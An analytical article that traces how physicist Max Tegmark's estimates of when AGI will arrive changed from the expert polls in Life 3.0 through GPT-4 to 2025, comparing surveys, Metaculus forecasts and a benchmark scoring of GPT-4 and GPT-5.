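# Max Tegmark's estimates of when AGI will arrive, from Life 3.0 to 2025

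## The expert polls in Life 3.0 and what Tegmark concluded from them

Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT who writes and campaigns on the future of artificial intelligence. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to keep powerful technologies beneficial. His view of when machines will match human intelligence has changed. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), he reported polls in which researchers typically put that event decades away. Since 2023 he has said that it may be only a few years off, and that progress has been faster than he expected.

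Tegmark defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans. He uses "human-level AI" as a synonym and reserves "superintelligence" for general intelligence far beyond the human level. An estimate of when AGI will arrive is called a timeline. Researchers' timelines differ so widely that pollsters usually report the median, with half the respondents naming an earlier year and half a later one. A single answer of "the year 4000" would push the average far into the future but hardly move the median.

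### The two conference polls

FLI began by trying to get AI researchers to talk about safety at invitation-only conferences. The first was in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and the second was at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Tegmark lists the guests at both. Guests in Puerto Rico included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever and the textbook author Stuart Russell, as well as economists, legal scholars and writers on AI risk such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Asilomar list is longer and adds several prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Dario Amodei.

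AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference answered a question from earlier surveys: how long will it be until there is at least a 50% chance that human-level AGI exists? Tegmark writes that their median answer was 2055 and that some guessed hundreds of years or more.

Each researcher names the year by which they think AGI is at least 50% likely to have arrived, and the median is the middle of those answers. So a median of 2055 does not mean that the group expected AGI in 2055. A researcher who gives that year may also see a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and a 10% chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2150.

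The figure that circulates for Asilomar is 2047, but the evidence for it is weaker. In its online mind map of *Life 3.0*, expanding.mind summarizes the experts' disagreement as "median ~2055/2047" without naming either conference. Tegmark gives 2055 for Puerto Rico, so 2047 is presumably the Asilomar median.

Neither poll was a representative sample of the field, because FLI chose whom to invite and a researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away has less reason to spend a few days discussing it. Some sceptics did come, including Ng, who attended Asilomar and had likened the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark does not say how many people answered the Puerto Rico poll, so readers cannot tell how much one or two different guests would have shifted the median.

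### 2045 or 2055

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a page on the Future of Life Institute's website, has almost the same passage about the Puerto Rico poll as the book, including the researchers who guessed hundreds of years. It gives the median as 2045.

Although the forecast is vague, the ten-year difference between the book's figure and the web page's matters because it changes the comparison with Asilomar. On the book's figure, the expected wait fell from 40 years in January 2015 (to 2055) to 30 years in January 2017 (to 2047), a drop of ten years in only two. On the web page's figure, the wait stayed at 30 years, and the median date moved from 2045 to 2047.

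In one account, leading researchers were already shortening their timelines well before the chatbots of the 2020s, during a period when DeepMind's programs beat the best human players at Go. In the other, they did not revise their timelines at all. A constant wait would also fit an old pattern. Müller and Bostrom (2016) remark in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when one asks.

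The book is probably the more reliable record of what Tegmark reported, because it appeared under his own name with a major publisher. The mind map repeats the book's figure, but it is only a digest of the book, so it adds little support. FLI's page lists both the book and a 2018 talk by Tegmark among its recommended references, so somebody edited the page after the book came out and left 2045 unchanged. The editor may have overlooked the figure, or 2045 may have been right all along. The passages in the book and on the page are so alike that one must be based on the other, and an error in a single digit would explain the difference.

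Neither passage refers to a record of the individual answers, so the question stays open. It is reasonable to cite 2055 as Tegmark's published figure, but the drop from 40 years to 30 is weak evidence that experts changed their minds. Even if 2055 is correct, the Asilomar guests were a different and larger group, and that alone could have moved the median.

### Two larger surveys of the time

Better-documented surveys existed, and Tegmark knew Bostrom and Katja Grace, who each led one and attended both FLI conferences. Müller and Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford, sent their questionnaire to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They avoided the term AGI, which they thought would put some respondents off, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to practise most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is weaker than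 AGI in Tegmark's sense, because a machine could meet it and still fail at many professions, or fall short of the best people in all of them.

The median respondent gave such a machine a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2040 figure partly reflects who replied. People from two Oxford conferences on AGI supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and their median was 2040. The other groups had later medians: 2048 for a conference on the philosophy of AI, 2050 for members of the Greek AI association, and 2050 for the 29 replies from the hundred most-cited AI authors. Answers varied widely, and the mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, 41 years after the median, because the form accepted any year up to 5000. Seven people ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages.

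Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed a broader population in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published the previous year at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their definition was much stricter, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

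Grace and colleagues got the 45-year figure by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves, and finding where the average crosses 50%, so it is not a median in the sense used so far. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, also published the plain medians in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). When the surveyed researchers answered the question in Müller and Bostrom's form, the median wait was 40 years, which AI Impacts converts to 2057.

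| Poll | Who answered | What must exist | Even chance by | Wait at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people in four groups | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 years |
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | AI researchers among FLI's guests | Human-level AGI | 2055 (book) or 2045 (web page) | 40 or 30 years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 conference authors | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2057 (plain median) or 2061 (averaged curves) | 40 or 45 years |
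| Asilomar, January 2017 | Presumably AI researchers among FLI's guests | Human-level AGI | 2047 | 30 years |

The weakest definition has the earliest date and the strictest has the latest, as Grace and colleagues say one should expect, other things being equal. The definition of AGI falls between them because it covers all cognitive tasks but does not require robots that fold laundry or machines that work for less than a human's wage. Both candidates for the Puerto Rico median, 2045 and 2055, also fall between the earliest and latest dates, so the larger surveys cannot be used to determine which is correct.

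Expert forecasts of AGI vary widely with the wording of the question and the background of the respondents. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could take over every occupation. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. Yet the combined forecast was 45 years for all tasks and 122 for all occupations. AI Impacts found that researchers asked to name the year of a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance at 40 years gave a median of 30%. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply in 30 years, against 74 for those who had studied in North America. Given differences this large, a ten-year shift between two informal polls is weak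 evidence that expert opinion changed.

The respondents seem not to have noticed how much their estimates differed. More than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

### "We simply don't know"

Tegmark concludes in the book that the world's leading experts disagree, "so we simply don't know", and he takes no date from the polls. He uses this to argue against certainty on either side. He calls it a myth that superhuman AGI will definitely arrive this century, and points out that the history of technology is full of failed promises. His examples range from flying cars to the plan that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues drew up for the summer of 1956, in which ten men were to make a significant advance on language, abstraction and self-improvement in machines within two months.

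He also calls it a myth that superhuman AGI will definitely not arrive this century. As an example of an expert wrongly ruling out a technology, he cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. To people who think superhuman machines are impossible in principle, Tegmark replies that a brain is a powerful computer made of quarks and electrons, and that no law of physics forbids a better arrangement of them.

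These anecdotes are enough to show that confident experts have been wrong in both directions, which is Tegmark's only purpose in using them, but they don't help in choosing between 2040 and 2090. His argument also has a small gap, because the polls asked about human-level AGI and the myths concern machines well above that level. Müller and Bostrom had also asked how soon after reaching human level machines would greatly surpass humans. Their median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. A reader who takes 2055 for human-level AGI could therefore put superintelligence in the 2080s or in the next century.

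Tegmark's own argument in the book is about the obstacles to AGI. He compares forecasting it to crossing unknown mountains, where the traveller sees only the nearest peak. He thinks one obstacle, computing power, has mostly gone. Published estimates put the power needed to simulate a brain at about 10^17 operations per second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which cost about $300 million. Matching the brain's intelligence may take far less. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the whole brain does about ten thousand times as much work as the retina, which a computer can reproduce with about a billion operations per second. That gives 10^13 operations per second, about the power of a $1,000 computer in 2015. The remaining obstacle is software, and Tegmark does not guess when it will be overcome. He sees "absolutely no guarantee" of human-level AGI in our lifetime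 or ever, but also no watertight argument against it.

Tegmark also lists as a myth the belief that people who worry about AI think it is only a few years away. He answers that most people on record as worrying about superhuman AGI guess that it is still at least decades away, which reads oddly given what he said later.

The worriers' case did not depend on a short timeline. Tegmark expects that work on many of the hard safety problems could itself last decades, and he thinks researchers should begin now unless they are completely sure that AGI will not come this century. He compares this to home insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will burn down. The argument depends mainly on the early end of the forecasts, and it holds whether the median is 2045 or 2055. Tegmark could have strengthened it with figures he did not quote alongside the median. Müller and Bostrom's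 respondents gave their milestone a 10% chance by 2022, and Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a much harder milestone the same chance by about 2025.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Tegmark in 2014 that he was 100% sure AGI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark wrote to ask whether he meant 99%, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%." Andrew Ng objected that worrying about AI risk could distract researchers and slow progress. Tegmark attributes Ng's priorities to his longer timelines. If he is right, much of the dispute about safety research came from disagreement about when AGI would arrive.

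The book gives no explicit forecast of Tegmark's own. The closest he comes is in the summary of its first chapter, where he writes that the "beneficial-AI movement" regards superhuman AGI as likely this century. He was a leading organiser of that movement, so he probably leaned the same way, but he attributes the view to the group and gives no year. In his career advice, he describes steering his own children towards work that machines were bad at, and he lists programmers, lawyers and artists among the relatively safe bets. He would hardly have chosen those jobs if he had expected AGI within ten years.

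### "Within decades"

Tegmark kept to the researchers' forecasts when he spoke to larger audiences, although the emphasis shifted. In his 2018 TED talk, which Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI* transcribes, he uses Moravec's image of a landscape of tasks. Height represents how hard a task is for AI to do at human level, and the sea level represents what AI can do today. The water is rising, so he advises against careers at the waterfront. AGI arrives when the water has covered everything and machines match human intelligence at all tasks. By this definition, Tegmark says, anyone who believes there will always be jobs that humans do better is predicting that AGI will never come. After AGI, AI would drive most further progress, and superintelligence might follow quickly.

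The picture doesn't show when AGI will arrive, and Tegmark gave no estimate of his own. He asked his audience whether AGI was coming any time soon and answered with other people's views. Brooks thought it would take hundreds of years. Hassabis was more optimistic, and recent surveys showed that most AI researchers shared his optimism and expected AGI "within decades", hence within the lifetime of many people in the room. Tegmark had used the surveys in the book to show that experts disagree, but in the talk he used them to show what most experts expect. Both are fair readings of the same data, though the talk would leave a firmer impression than the book. "Within decades" is a loose phrase that could mean 2045, 2055 or the 2080s.

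Tegmark also cites polls in an Arizona State University interview from about the same time, Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*. He says most AI researchers in polls think AGI will come "within a matter of decades", and he gives this as his reason for starting to prepare now. When the host later asks where the field stands and what to look forward to in a couple of years, he replies that the AI community disagrees about how long AGI will take and that most researchers say decades. He offers no date of his own. Yet he had already seen experts overestimate how long progress would take. He tells the host that only a few years earlier, people had thought it would take decades for machines to beat humans at Go, and it had already happened.

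## GPT-4 and Tegmark's reasons for revising his view

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, or program that learns to write by predicting the next word of a text. Tegmark presents it as the event that overturned the experts' timelines. In interviews that year, he gave four reasons for expecting AGI much sooner than most people had thought. Only one depends on GPT-4, and he had held the other three, at least in outline, before it came out.

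### What he said in 2021 and 2022

Tegmark's earlier remarks about timing were loose. In 2015, the columnist David Pogue's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* quoted him as saying that the AI people worry about might exist in "20 years or 50 years or 100 years". In January 2021, he said in *Max Tegmark*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that AGI "might take decades", which left "some time, hopefully" to make it safe.

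GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, had already impressed Tegmark, but he thought something was missing. A neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain that learns from examples, can recognise patterns, much as a dog does when it catches a ball. Humans can also put what they have learned into symbols. Galileo, for example, could presumably catch an apple when he was young, and was later able to write down the parabola it follows. Tegmark thought AGI would have to combine the two abilities.

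Tegmark saw two ways to reach AGI. Companies could keep building bigger networks that nobody understood until one was as smart as a human, which he called reckless. Or researchers could extract what a network had learned and rebuild it in a form they could check, which his own group at MIT was trying to do. So he took seriously the possibility that making networks bigger would be enough to reach AGI, and it frightened him.

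Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution ...*, published an interview with Tegmark that they had recorded in May 2022 for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Tegmark still cited polls in which researchers expected AI to do basically all human jobs in a matter of decades. His own bet was that AGI, "and a fair bit beyond it", would come "in our lifetime", which for a man of about 55 covers perhaps thirty or forty years. When Wiblin asked why people talked about a few decades and not a few years, Tegmark called recent progress "very striking" and said that many things had happened faster than the experts FLI polled in 2015 had predicted, but he gave no year.

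He also called the models "still fairly dumb". The day before, he had asked one to multiply 11 by 13, and it couldn't. He said published papers made the models look better than they were because researchers picked the best examples, and that a little prodding showed the models understood the world less well than a five-year-old. "Fortunately there's still quite a ways to go," he added. Ten months before GPT-4, Tegmark believed that AI was advancing faster than experts had forecast, but he did not think AGI was close.

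### Language and common knowledge

Albergotti (2023) interviewed Tegmark for the news site Semafor in September 2023, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. By then Tegmark thought it "quite likely" that AGI was very close. He said that learning human language and common knowledge "might have been the biggest stumbling blocks holding us back".

Common knowledge is the everyday facts that people rely on without stating, for example that a dropped glass breaks or that nobody can be in two cities at once. Programmers tried for decades to write such facts down as rules, but a language model learns them from text.

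Of the four reasons, this one best explains why Tegmark changed his mind, because it is based on an observable event. In the mountain crossing described in *Life 3.0*, GPT-4 would be one peak the traveller has passed. Nobody can tell whether it was the highest until the crossing is over, which is presumably why Tegmark said "might".

Microsoft researchers who tested GPT-4 during its development were impressed too. One of them, Sébastien Bubeck, led a team that reported "sparks" of AGI in a paper that also covers the model's limitations. "Sparks" suits a system that does many things as well as a person but does others badly, which is not AGI in Tegmark's sense.

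Tegmark had also found an answer to his own complaint, made in 2022, that language models lacked a child's picture of the world. In a 2023 TED talk, summarized in Video Highlight's *How to Keep AI Under Control*, he acknowledged sceptics who question whether the models understand anything. He replied that researchers had found a literal map of the world inside Meta's Llama-2 model, and that AI can represent abstract ideas such as truth and falsehood geometrically. Since the map came from Llama-2, GPT-4 was not the only model behind his revision.

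### Predicting the next word

Tegmark explained his reasons more fully in another interview with Fridman, published in April 2023. They recorded it a few hours before FLI published its letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Madhav's *Summary*, a listener's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Tegmark's arguments. One is that training a model on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, produces surprisingly complex and general behaviour.

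During training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The computer then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right word slightly more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Parameters that encode some geography predict certain words better, so training favours them even though nobody teaches the model geography.

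Tegmark's example in 2022 came from PaLM, a Google language model. A user says they are going to "this mountain with the faces on it" and asks for the capital of the state to the east. To answer, the model has to recognise Mount Rushmore, place it in South Dakota, identify Minnesota as the state to the east and name Saint Paul. Tegmark said that seven years earlier, many researchers would have thought this impossible without fundamental breakthroughs in logic-based systems. Instead, engineers had taken a fairly simple design and kept adding data and computing power. He called this "the worst-case scenario" because he had hoped for slower progress that produced systems people could understand.

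So Tegmark had drawn this lesson from PaLM and its contemporaries well before GPT-4. GPT-4 added evidence that the recipe still worked. In 2022 he had said he was hoping for new obstacles, and a disappointing GPT-4 would have suggested that one had appeared. GPT-4's success doesn't show that the recipe leads all the way to AGI. The recipe also involved more than next-word prediction, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback too.

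### Mechanical birds and "lousy software"

Tegmark calls it a fallacy that engineers must understand the brain before they can match it. People who believe this expect AGI to come late, because neuroscience is slow. He says it took a century longer to work out how birds fly than to build another kind of flying machine. Evolution had to produce a bird that assembles and repairs itself, is made of a few common kinds of atom and survives on little food. Aircraft makers can ignore these constraints, and he is "quite confident" that there are similarly easier ways to build human-level intelligence.

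He made this argument in full in 2022 and repeated it in April 2023. It is a good reply to one kind of sceptic, but it only removes a reason for expecting a long wait and does not favour any particular date. It also cannot explain why Tegmark changed his mind, since he already held it when he said there was quite a ways to go. GPT-4 did give him a better example, because its engineers had reproduced an ability that people associate with human minds without knowing how the brain produces it.

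His point about inefficiency is more speculative. According to the *Summary*, Tegmark said that researchers who look inside language models find facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, stored in sparse matrices, which are large tables of numbers that are mostly zero. This wastes space, and he thought that small fixes to such flaws might improve performance suddenly, while more data and hardware would improve it only gradually. In September he told Albergotti that the industry was "compensating for our incredibly lousy software" with far more hardware than necessary. He takes the human brain as proof that something better is possible, because it runs on about 20 watts and can still do a lot that GPT-4 cannot.

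In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark named software as the remaining obstacle to AGI and treated it as a reason for uncertainty. By 2023, he saw bad software as a reason to expect rapid progress, because companies had built GPT-4 despite it.

But room for improvement doesn't tell us how soon anyone will make the improvements. By Tegmark's own analogy, imitating a bird took a century longer than flying, so matching the brain's efficiency may take much longer than matching its abilities. Better software might also make a model like GPT-4 cheaper to run without making it smarter. Even if Tegmark is right that AGI could find ways to do the same work with far less hardware, those savings would come only after AGI exists, so they don't bring it closer.

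### Whose mistake it was

In his 2023 TED talk, Tegmark revisited the warning he had given from the same stage in 2018. According to Video Highlight's automatic summary, he admitted that he had been wrong and that things had gone even worse than he expected, in politics as well as technology. He was surprised that governments had let AI companies get so far without meaningful regulation, and he returned to his landscape of tasks to show how fast AI had advanced. The summary is a guide to his meaning, not his exact words. In 2018 he had given only other people's dates for AGI, so he had none of his own to retract.

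When Tegmark discusses dates, he attributes the mistake to the experts. He told Albergotti that three years earlier "most experts were predicting we were decades away". This is partly fair, because although he had passed on their predictions for years, he often warned that they disagreed, and by 2022 he was saying that AI had advanced faster than many of them had forecast. But his own bet that year, that AGI would arrive within a lifetime, was hardly bolder than theirs.

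### Two meanings of AGI

In his remark about the experts, Tegmark also changed the meaning of AGI. He described what they had thought was decades away as AGI with enough command of language and everyday facts to pass for a person, and said "GPT-4 gave us that". This standard is roughly the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. In 2018 he had required AI to match humans at all tasks. AGI had arrived in March 2023 by the weaker standard but not by the stricter one. Tegmark evidently agreed that the stricter one had not been met, since later in the same interview he spoke of AGI as still to come. He was more careful in the TED talk, where he mentioned the Turing test as one sign of progress and said that AI was on track to match humans at all cognitive tasks.

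The surveys behind "decades" were about the stricter standard or something near it, not about when a machine would hold a convincing conversation, so GPT-4 did not prove those forecasts wrong. A researcher who said 2055 in Puerto Rico could have used GPT-4 in 2023 and kept the same date without contradiction.

But that researcher would have had good reason to reconsider. Suppose that in 2020 someone expected AGI in 30 years, with language and common knowledge taking 20 of them and everything else another 10. If language takes three years instead, the forecast moves from 2050 to 2033, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the remaining tasks. If language was only five of the 30 years, the forecast moves to 2048. The size of the revision therefore depends on whether language was the biggest obstacle, and Tegmark hedged on that point. If researchers work on all the obstacles at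 once, AGI arrives when the last one is solved, so solving any other early doesn't change the date.

Early success with language may also show that a forecaster had the wrong picture of how AI advances. For example, a researcher might see a 20% chance that simple training and more computing power will be enough for most cognitive tasks, which would put AGI 10 years away, and an 80% chance that each major ability needs its own breakthrough, which would put it 40 years away. The average wait is 34 years. If a system like GPT-4 was five times as likely to appear by 2023 under the first view as under the second, then by Bayes' rule its arrival raises the odds of the first view from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of about 56%. The average wait falls to about 23 years.

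These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Tegmark's inference is reasonable within limits. A surprise about language should shorten a forecast of AGI, perhaps by a decade or more. Shortening it from decades to a few years also requires believing that language was most of the problem, or that the same methods will soon solve the rest, and GPT-4 alone could not establish either.

### From an early start to a pause

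Tegmark told Albergotti that people had worried less in the past because they "figured we have decades to sort that out". He had never held that view himself. In 2022, as in the book, he wanted safety research to start at once, not the night before someone switched AGI on. But a long timeline did affect what he asked for. In the 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he wanted much more money for safety research and said that "we should not try to slow down the technology".

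Starting now is enough if AGI is 30 years away and the safety problems take 30 years to solve, but if AGI is only a few years away, researchers must either work much faster or get more time. In 2022 Tegmark still found it "hard to envision" humanity deciding to stop for a while. By spring 2023, according to the *Summary*, he did not see safety research keeping up with AI development and regarded a coordinated global pause as the only chance. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a clip of a conversation with Fridman, he says he is "very confident" that company heads would lose control of AGI if it came "very very soon" and as a black box.

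A six-month pause would not have closed a gap of decades, and Tegmark says he never expected an immediate one. His main aim with the letter was to make the subject respectable, because people had kept their worries to themselves for fear of being called Luddites. He wanted governments to set safety standards that companies would have to meet in advance, as drug makers must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. These would slow the riskiest work while policymakers caught up.

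Tegmark did not claim to know when AGI would come, and his case for slowing down doesn't need a firm date. A serious chance that AGI is a few years away may be enough, just as a serious chance of AGI this century was enough in 2017 to justify starting safety research. But halting the largest training runs sacrifices far more than funding researchers does, so it requires better evidence that AGI is near. His policy argument therefore depended on his timeline much more than it had in *Life 3.0*.

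## The claim that AGI is only a few years away

In a September 2023 interview with Albergotti, Tegmark mentioned several dates for AGI, all taken from other people. Albergotti asked whether AI had advanced faster or slower than he expected in the six months since the pause letter. "About as expected," Tegmark said, and he cited a Metaculus forecast of 2026 for AGI, with superintelligence within a year after that. Metaculus pools many people's forecasts on questions with written resolution rules.

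Albergotti then asked whether Tegmark believed it would happen that fast. He answered that he was "very humble" about not knowing. He was frightened that company leaders and leading AI researchers had stopped talking about decades and now spoke of "two years from now, one year from now". He thought AGI was "quite likely" very close but gave no figure. Later he compared the AI companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff in fog so thick that nobody knows where the edge is.

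Tegmark didn't say which leaders he meant. One leader who spoke publicly that year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the answer depended on the threshold. He is quoted in a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, as saying that a model might be only two or three years away from seeming like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. That threshold is close to the Turing test and well short of AGI. *2023 in AI predictions*, a list compiled by a member of the forum LessWrong, quotes Stuart Russell on the same shift in opinion: "Everyone has gone from 30-50 years, to 3-5 years." So others had also noticed that timelines had shortened, but the one or two years Tegmark reported was at the short end.

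Tegmark's Metaculus date of 2026 fits the site's question about "weak" AGI, which required much less than AGI in his sense. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a forum post from March 2023, reports that forecasters expected weak AGI in a little over two years, or about 2025, and AGI, a separate question, in about ten, or 2033. The words "for the advent of AGI" are in square brackets in the published interview, so Semafor's editors evidently supplied them, and Tegmark may have been more specific than the text suggests. But a reader of the interview would have taken 2026 as the forecast for AGI, which Metaculus had recently put about seven years later.

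### "Within three years"

Tegmark is also credited with a forecast, dated December 2023, of AGI "within three years". Its likely source is a social-media post quoted in *2023 in AI predictions*. Tegmark wrote that, on Metaculus, "the time left to weak AGI has plummeted from 20 years to 3" in 18 months. The compiler files each prediction under the month it falls due, here November 2026, so Tegmark presumably posted it in November 2023.

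In the post, Tegmark specifies weak AGI and credits Metaculus. But in the next sentence he drops the word "weak" and warns that people who still call AGI a "long-term" possibility might be called dinosaurs. He was using a forecast of the easier milestone as evidence about the harder one. The compiler of the list cautions that people who pass on a prediction don't necessarily agree with it. In the next entry, which reads like a comment on the same forecast, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen says that within three years "you will either be dead or have a god as a servant".

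The December date may come from Tegmark's 2023 TED talk, which TED Talks Daily reissued as a podcast on 22 December. According to Video Highlight, he said that estimates of the time until AGI had fallen from decades to only a few years, and that some experts expected superintelligence a few years after AGI. TED went further in its description of the talk, calling superintelligent AI likely within a few years. Someone may have combined the three years in the post with the date of the podcast, and so turned a Metaculus forecast of weak AGI into Tegmark's personal prediction of AGI.

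### From 2026 to "the coming decade"

Tegmark set out the forecasts more carefully in *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay in which he argues that the United States should not race China to AGI. He keeps his usual definition of AGI, which he credits to Shane Legg, and labels the Metaculus forecast, which by then stood at 2027, as one of weak AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible, and Amodei had said something similar. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun all thought AGI likely in the next 5 to 15 years (2029 to 2039). Andrew Ng and many others expected it much later.

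Tegmark concludes that "we clearly cannot discount the possibility" of AGI in the coming decade. This is a milder claim than the one he made to Albergotti in 2023, when he thought it quite likely that AGI was very close.

He also writes that the Metaculus forecast "has now dropped to 2027". That was much earlier than the forecast in 2022, but later than the 2026 date he had cited thirteen months before. The expected wait was still roughly three years, because the date had moved later by about as much time as had passed. Since he gives only whole years, the forecast could have slipped by anything from a few days to almost two years.

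After that he mostly argued without dates. Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024) reports that at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2024, he repeated the joke about dinosaurs and said that people had to "stop being confident that AGI is some kind of long-term thing". His evidence was AI's mastery of language, robots that could fold laundry, and investment larger than the inflation-adjusted budget of the Manhattan Project. In a June 2025 interview excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he said that "we're much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than to learning how to control it. That compares two unknown dates and could be true whether AGI is three or twenty years away.

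In October 2025, FLI launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement gives no date for superintelligence. Hardin (2026) writes in the announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that leading AI experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. He defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, a slightly lower bar than AI far beyond human level at all of them. Tegmark's quotation in the announcement is about public opinion. As president of FLI he presumably accepted the ten-year figure, but FLI attributes it to the experts. FLI's page is now dated 27 March 2026, so the forecast looks more recent than it is.

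| Date | What was to arrive | When | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, Albergotti | AGI, probably the weak version | 2026 | Metaculus |
| Same interview | Superintelligence | Within a year of AGI | Metaculus |
| Same interview | AGI | One or two years | Company leaders and colleagues |
| Same interview | AGI | "Quite likely" very close | Tegmark |
| 2023 TED talk, Video Highlight | AGI | A few years | Unnamed recent predictions |
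| Same talk | Superintelligence | A few years after AGI | Some experts |
| About November 2023, *2023 in AI predictions* | Weak AGI | Three years | Metaculus |
| October 2024, *The Hopium Wars* | Weak AGI | 2027 | Metaculus |
| Same essay | AGI | 2027 | Aschenbrenner and Amodei |
| Same essay | AGI | 5 to 15 years | Altman, Hassabis, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun |
| Same essay | AGI | Possible in the coming decade | Tegmark |
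| October 2025, Hardin | Superintelligence | Less than ten years | "Leading AI experts" |

Every specific year in the table comes from someone other than Tegmark. His own judgements are "very close" and "the coming decade". He does not seem to have given a dated forecast in 2026, but that doesn't show that he changed his mind.

### The score for GPT-4

Tegmark has put his name to one cautious short-range forecast. He wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) with 32 others, including Bengio and Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models. *A Definition of AGI* concludes that the remaining barriers make AGI, by its definition, "unlikely in the next year".

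They define AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This is somewhat weaker than Tegmark's usual definition, because a well-educated adult cannot do every cognitive task that some human can do. It also excludes physical skills. To make the definition measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from it, divide each into narrower ones, and give example tasks to test them. Each broad ability is worth 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

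| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

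The tasks are often simple for people. To test long-term memory, someone might ask the model to recall an address mentioned earlier that day, or to summarize the ending of a draft it saw the day before. One reasoning question is whether a shopper who picks up a closed can knows that the chips inside are mouldy. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand, so two graders could reach different totals.

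The scores suggest that Tegmark was largely right about what GPT-4 had achieved. GPT-4 earned 14 of the 20 points for general knowledge and for reading and writing, including full marks for common sense. It earned only 13 of the 80 points for the other eight abilities, so it was not close to AGI, even on this weaker definition. Language and common knowledge may still have been the biggest obstacles to AGI, because points don't measure how hard an ability is to build.

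GPT-4's zero for reasoning seems to conflict with the Microsoft team's claim that the model showed sparks of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how that team showed GPT-4 solving novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The two findings can both be true if GPT-4 solved many of those tasks by adapting patterns from its training, since Hendrycks and colleagues want reasoning tested on problems that learned habits alone cannot solve.

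GPT-5 doesn't qualify as AGI either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system has to match a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities, so excellent mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about total scores, noting that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. By the time the Hendrycks paper appeared, the two years that Tegmark's colleagues had mentioned in September 2023 had passed.

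A low score for GPT-4 doesn't rule out a short timeline, because later systems could improve quickly. The total score rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, and the score would reach 100% in early 2029.

There are good reasons not to trust that calculation. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, and the graded version of GPT-4 could neither see images nor process sound. More importantly, 23 of the 43 missing points are for speed and for storing and retrieving memories, where GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4. Engineers might fix some of these weaknesses quickly, such as slow control of a mouse pointer, but scores that haven't improved give no basis for predicting when the others will be fixed.

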